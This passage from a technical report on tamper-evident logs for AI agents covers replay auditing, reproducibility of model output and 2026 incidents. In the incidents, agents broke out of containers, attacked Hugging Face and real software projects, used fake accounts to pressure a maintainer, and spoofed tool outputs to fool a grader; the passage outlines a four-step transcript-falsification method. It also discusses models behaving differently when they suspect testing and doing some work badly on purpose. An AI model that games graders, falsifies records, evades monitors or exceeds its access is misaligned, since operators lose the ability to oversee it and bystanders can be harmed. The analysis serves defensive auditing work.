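Haeberlen and colleagues tested their system on Counterstrike, an online shooting game. It could detect all 26 of the cheating programs they found on discussion forums. At least four would be detectable however someone built them, including one that gave a player unlimited ammunition, which no correct run of the game allows. A determined player could redesign the others to avoid detection. For example, a program that aims the player's weapon could run on a separate computer and send false inputs to the virtual machine's USB port. Recording reduced the game's speed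 from 158 to 137 frames a second and produced 148 megabytes of compressed log per hour.

The designers had to prevent players from installing software in the virtual machine, because the replay would otherwise reinstall any cheating program and find no difference. A replay also cannot detect misuse of a flaw in the agreed software, since the reference copy has the same flaw.

Both limits matter for AI agents. Suppose the harness runs in such a virtual machine and calls a model on the provider's servers. Replay could expose a harness altered to falsify its record, as in the tests by Dai and colleagues. But the model's replies enter the harness as inputs, so if the model requests a command that copies a customer file to a stranger, the reference harness will run it too, and the replay will succeed. An agent with a shell can also install programs as part of its ordinary work.

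The replay also depends on the model's replies being genuine. If the provider doesn't sign them, the operator could invent a reply and log it as an input. To rule this out, an auditor would have to check that the model produced the reply.

### Reproducing a model's output

A model produces text in short pieces called tokens. It computes a score for each possible next token, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. An auditor who knows the random seed can repeat the random part, but the scores still differ slightly between runs. Computers round each sum, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of addition depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests the server is processing together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model received the same input 1,000 times, with randomness switched off, and gave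 80 different outputs.

Their own method tolerates these differences. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished reply through a trusted copy of the model, adds the same random noise to the scores as the provider did, and finds the token it would have picked at each position. Over 98% of tokens match. Where they differ, the verifier computes

δ = z(verifier's token) − z(provider's token),

where z is a token's score with the noise included. Rounding usually produces small values of δ, while using the wrong model or settings produces larger ones. Within 300 tokens, this almost perfectly distinguished the correct model from a version compressed to 4-bit numbers.

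The method averages over many tokens because a single token usually carries too little information. It suits a customer who wants to know whether a provider is running the promised model. It may be less useful to an investigator who suspects that someone changed one word in a long reply, especially if the model had given the original word and its replacement almost equal probabilities.

Karvonen and colleagues also warn about methods that compare only a fingerprint of the model's internal state. A dishonest provider could write any text, run the model on it and record a fingerprint that would match exactly. The match would show that the model had processed the text, but not that the model had generated it.

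A repeated run can match the original exactly if the server records the right information. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) got results identical to the last bit by using the same type of processor, software, number format and division of work between processors. The main thing that changes from moment to moment is the number of requests in a batch, so the server also has to record that number for each pass through the model. The content of the other requests made no difference.

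Cankaya found real randomness only in a few routines for compressed models, in which parallel calculations add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Switching to another routine removed the randomness.

Karvonen and colleagues expected statistical checks to remain necessary because providers use varied hardware. Cankaya's work weakens that argument, since an emulator running on ordinary processors predicted the exact results of four types of Nvidia chip. But most of the tests covered individual parts of a small model, and one covered a full pass through it. Auditing months of an agent's work this way could take a lot of computation.

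*EigenAI* (2026) reduces the computation needed for checking by accepting outputs by default and recomputing them only in a dispute. It fixes the processor type, software version and random seeds in advance. *TensorCommitments* (2026) aims to let a customer check a result without running the model again. Cryptographic proofs can do this in principle, but Karvonen and colleagues estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply with one such system would take about 18 days.

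Recomputing a reply also requires the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. If the weights are secret, only the provider or an inspector with access to them can recompute the reply.

### No reference for correct conduct

Even a perfect replay shows only that a particular model produced a particular reply to a particular input. In PeerReview, the reference software defines correct behaviour, so any deviation from it is a fault. For an agent, the reference would be the model itself. If training gave the model wrong aims, the reference copy would have the same aims, so replay would reproduce every harmful decision and detect no fault.

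Auditors therefore also need written rules. PeerReview suggests this for systems with a formal specification, where auditors can check the log directly instead of replaying it. An agent's operator could write a rule such as "no customer file leaves the company without an approval" and have an ordinary program check the log against it. The table compares this check with the two kinds of replay, assuming that the model's output can be reproduced exactly.

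| What went wrong | Replaying the harness | Replaying the model | Checking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody altered the harness to falsify its record | Finds it | May find a changed reply, but not an omitted one | Misses it |
| The operator invented a model reply | Misses it, unless the provider signs replies | Finds it | Misses it |
| The provider used a cheaper model | Misses it | Finds it | Misses it |
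| The model chose to send a customer file to a stranger | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it, if the log records the transfer |

An agent can obey the wording of a written rule and still defeat its purpose, which is the weakness Haeberlen and colleagues describe. For example, if the rule covers only files, the agent could paste a file's contents into an email.

### Messages to outside parties

PeerReview's exchange of signed messages works with AI agents almost unchanged. It doesn't require a reproducible model or a definition of good conduct, and it works even if the agent has held its own keys since the first entry. Each signed message to an honest outside party, such as a supplier, anchors the entries before it.

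The supplier's software has to take part, which an ordinary mail server doesn't. The supplier must also keep the signed statements and compare them with what the operator sees. Otherwise, the agent could keep one history for the supplier and another for the operator. Some acts, such as deleting a local file, involve no outside party.

Misconduct in messages between two dishonest agents can also go undetected. In a variant of the storage example, C breaks the rules in its dealings with B, and B conceals this. A can't detect C's misconduct unless B shares what it knows.

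### Witnesses that share a fault

A company with many agents might use other AI agents as witnesses because people review too slowly. The estimate φ^ψ would then be misleading, since it assumes that witnesses fail independently. Copies of one model may all overlook the same kind of misconduct, or all be willing to hide it.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance of such a shared fault. The chance that all the witnesses fail is then at least 2%, whether there are five of them or fifty. If the witnesses failed independently, five that each had a 10% chance of failing would all fail only 0.001% of the time. Using models from different developers should help, but those models may still share some faults.

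Many of the checks don't need an AI witness, because ordinary programs can compare signed roots, replay a harness and apply fixed rules. An AI witness is useful mainly for judging whether an action was wrong even though it broke no written rule.

Relying on such judgements also gives up PeerReview's other guarantee, that witnesses can't convict a correct node even if all of them are dishonest. This guarantee holds because every accusation comes with evidence that others can check mechanically. A model's opinion that an agent acted in bad faith can't be checked that way, so a faulty witness could accuse an innocent agent.

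## How far AI agents have behaved like this adversary

An agent can falsify its own log only if it can compromise computer systems, can access the systems that record it, and has a reason to interfere with the record. An agent can meet one of these conditions without the others. A model that can take over a company's network may ignore the log, and an agent with a strong reason to change its log may lack access to the machine that holds the authoritative copy.

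### Ability to compromise systems

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated company networks used for practice attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a company network with a reviewed security design and no deliberately planted way in. Both models compromised it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

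Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that all 12 GPT-6.2 Astra runs succeeded. If the model's true success rate were below about 78%, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be less than 5% (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05), so the true rate under these conditions is probably above 78%.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. The extra access matters less for judging an operator's own agent, which usually starts with an account and a shell that an outsider would first have to obtain. The absence of defenders matters more, because AISI was testing whether a model could find and follow a route through the network, not whether it could do so without leaving log entries that a defender would notice.

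Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Its average success rate on vulnerability research and exploitation tasks was 100%, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Evasion is probably the skill that matters most for hiding from a log, and on those tasks it scored 52%, compared with 51% for Sol.

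### Access to the record

The closest known case to an agent working against its own record occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts from the incident. Two of the three work for METR, an independent evaluator, and the third works for Redwood Research.

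OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found that they could leave one another messages in an internal store of software packages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

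The agents moved quickly. One could read files on a Hugging Face server by about 04:40 on 11 July, and another could run its own code there by about 16:00. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, after the main coordinators had stopped running.

The agents also worked on the records of their own activity. Each agent ran in a container, an isolated compartment on a larger virtual machine.

| Record | Did agents gain access? | What they tried | Result |
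|---|---|---|---|
| Log files inside the container | Yes | Editing and deleting entries | No effect on the transcripts, which a separate mechanism recorded |
| New tool outputs, on their way to the transcript | Yes, after breaking out of the container | Replacing real outputs with false ones | False outputs in at least 96 transcripts |
| Earlier transcript entries | No known case | Triggering resets that would wipe recent entries | No known success |
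| The message board | Administrator rights to the package store by 13 July | Editing and deleting messages | No known success |

The first row is a documented case of AI agents altering logs, and Wijk and colleagues describe such edits as common. Most of these agents understood that the files were probably not the authoritative copy, and some edited them anyway in case it helped.

The false outputs in the second row required more skill. In the early version, an agent went through four steps.

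1. It broke out of its container and started a background program on the surrounding virtual machine.
2. It made an ordinary tool call containing a trigger word it had chosen.
3. The background program intercepted the call and put false text in front of the real output.
4. The transcript recorded the altered output as if the command had produced it.

Two days later, agents could suppress the real output altogether. In one test, a command should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but it returned "SPOOFTEST" immediately. Within hours, they could show one command in the transcript while running another.

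A hash chain would have sealed "SPOOFTEST" like any other output, because the text was already false when it reached the recorder. A second record helps only if the agent can't falsify it too. Dai and colleagues caught false test results by taking each program's exit code from the operating system. But one of OpenAI's agents learned to fake its commands' return codes, so an operator would need to collect such evidence from outside the virtual machine.

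The method was limited because agents had to set it up through tool calls that appeared in the transcript, and they couldn't receive any output that the transcript didn't also show. Every false output the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

These agents resembled the classical intruder in one respect. Many had worked out a flag by cheating and wanted to remove the earlier entry that showed it from the transcript. They had no control over the recorder when it wrote that entry, and they never found a way to change the entry afterwards. They managed only to falsify new entries, which forward integrity does not protect.

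The transcripts were also incomplete because containers sometimes reset, for reasons unrelated to concealment. A reset erased the latest part of the transcript and the agent's memory of it. Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the transcripts held slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board that week. They could make this estimate only because the board was a separate record of the same events.

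The agents gained more access after the period that Wijk and colleagues studied. OpenAI said at the Black Hat security conference that by 19 July, agents had administrator permissions on a cluster that ran the package store. It also reported that agents compromised more of its infrastructure between 13 and 19 July, so Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that some agents edited old transcript entries during those days.

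OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, so the oldest messages had been open to alteration for about 12 days. Agents held administrator permissions on the last of those days. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents materially altered the board, because they had little reason to, but the investigators had no transcripts from 19 July to check this against.

### Why the agents tampered

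Agents in this incident falsified outputs because they expected to be graded on their transcripts. They had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check whether they had obtained the flag through the specified flaw. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had already worked out.

At least 20% of the agents in the dataset clearly expressed interest in tampering with their transcripts. When they gave a reason in the cases the investigators saw, it was always to fool the scorer rather than people. They showed no interest in altering their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, so the transcripts contained their plans to deceive the scorer.

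An agent that isn't hostile to its operator may still falsify a record if it believes a better-looking one will earn a better score. Operators who use logs to grade or train agents may give them this incentive.

The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but very rarely about hiding from people. In one of the clearer cases, an agent submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face project and labelled it temporary network diagnostics. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

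These findings depend partly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which Wijk and colleagues used to analyse most of the transcripts because they were so long. About 5% of the agents were copies of Sol. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and its account of the mislabelled code didn't make clear that the act was malicious. The investigators didn't catch Sol lying, but they weren't confident they would have. The shared faults that weaken AI witnesses may therefore have made concealment look rarer than it was.

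### Incidents without concealment

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

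Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, coordinate with other agents or evade oversight in any of the four. It attributed the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task.

The four incidents comprised seven runs, none of which involved concealment. Even if the runs were independent, that result would be compatible with a true concealment rate as high as 35%, since 0.65^7 is about 5%. The evidence is weaker than that because four of the runs were repeats of one exercise. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents, but it looked for signs of internet access, not altered logs.

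An unaltered record can still mislead if the reasoning in it is biased. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, and in July Anthropic took such statements as evidence of what its models believed. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. When it reran the model with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

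The incidents also show that an intact record can go unread for months. One incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't identify it until August because its first search missed the relevant transcripts.

Anthropic says that Claude Mythos Preview used low-level access to running programs to search for users' credentials. An agent with the same access to a logger's memory could look for the logger's current signing key, though Anthropic doesn't report that any model has done this.

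### The UK institute's incident and its replay

In a similar incident at AISI in July, agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one security challenge, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten to Mythos 5, which accounted for 43 of the runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

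This was deliberate deception, but it was aimed at the maintainer. AISI's security team discovered the incident through unusual data transfers out of the institute's research systems and contained it within about an hour. A record of traffic at the network's edge can reveal an incident before anyone reads the agent's own account.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the moment before the attack. They gave Mythos 5 a summary of its earlier work, along with up to 16 statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. A simulator answered its tool calls, so no action reached the internet. With all 16 statements included, the model attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

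Six of the seven models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. An auditor who interviews an agent can therefore get an accurate answer that doesn't predict what the agent will do. When the models attacked, their written reasoning mentioned possible harm only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. If the reasoning in a log doesn't mention harm, that is weak evidence that the act was harmless.

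### Models that say they are being tested

Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model in the replay with no attacks to analyse. Järviniemi and colleagues think it may have held back partly because it was aware that someone might be evaluating its alignment. It mentioned this possibility in its reasoning more than earlier Anthropic models did. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

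XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes AISI and Anthropic as disagreeing about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they knew they were being tested. Both may contribute. In its September assessment, Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning. But when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident, its newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. That was true of the recreation but not of the original incident, so it is hard to know how the newer models would behave on a real system.

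The same uncertainty affects tests for log tampering. Suppose a model never tampers when it suspects a test, but tampers in 5% of other runs. If it never suspects a test, the chance of seeing no tampering in 100 test runs is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If it suspects a test in 80% of runs, the overall rate of tampering falls to 1%, and the chance of seeing none rises to 37%. A clean result is then weak evidence of how the model would treat its log in ordinary work.

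### Poor work in a complete log

An agent can also mislead its operator without altering the log or leaving anything out of it. Its training might, for example, have left it inclined to do some kinds of work badly without saying so, such as by abandoning a solution that works.

A tamper-evident log would record each abandoned solution exactly as the model produced it, and the entries would pass every check. Automated monitors can miss misconduct even in a complete record.

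A single session wouldn't reveal the problem either if the agent often fails at such work anyway. An operator would have to compare the agent's success rate on the affected kind of task with its rate on equally hard ordinary tasks. If those rates were 40% and 50%, the operator would need about 200 independent tasks of each kind before the gap was twice its standard error. A log can supply the data, but somebody has to set up matched tasks first.

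### Whether to plan for the worst case

The 2026 record somewhat supports the view that planning for a fully hostile agent is premature. None of the incidents described here involved an agent that controlled its logger from the first entry and secretly rewrote the history. The agents that tried to change old transcript entries are not known to have succeeded, and the false outputs were small tests meant for a scorer. The 7% of transcripts with false outputs came only from agents that used the message board, a subset of the at least tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched.

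The settings were also unusual: the models were doing hacking exercises with some of their safeguards off, and in several cases the assigned task had no permitted solution. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its four incidents unlikely in ordinary use. An operator whose agent sorts invoices might reasonably pay to prevent errors before paying for defences against an agent that forges its log.

The opposing view is that a threat model should be based on what an agent can do and access, whatever its intentions appear to be. Intentions are hard to establish, even from a full transcript, as Anthropic's change of mind shows. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Agents' abilities are also changing quickly: only eight months passed between the first success on AISI's weakly defended network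 and the results on Zero Energy. Constantin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says organisations must reassess their resilience now. One of the Hugging Face investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

An operator who waits for clear evidence of hostile intent can't go back and anchor the entries from the months before, which strengthens this second view. That evidence may also never appear if the agent controls the only record that could contain it.

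For cheap precautions, the disagreement has little practical effect. OpenAI's investigators could trust most of what they read because a separate mechanism had recorded the transcripts, and an operator has good reason to arrange that even if the only worry is a crash. The choice is harder for costly measures, such as having a person approve each irreversible action. If such a measure cost $10,000 per deployment and reliably prevented an undetected falsification that would cost $1 million, it would pay for itself whenever the chance of falsification exceeded 1% per deployment. To be 95% confident that the chance is lower, an operator would need about 300 comparable deployments without tampering, each checked against an independent record. Anthropic's seven runs fall far short, and OpenAI's 1,300 transcripts did contain tampering.
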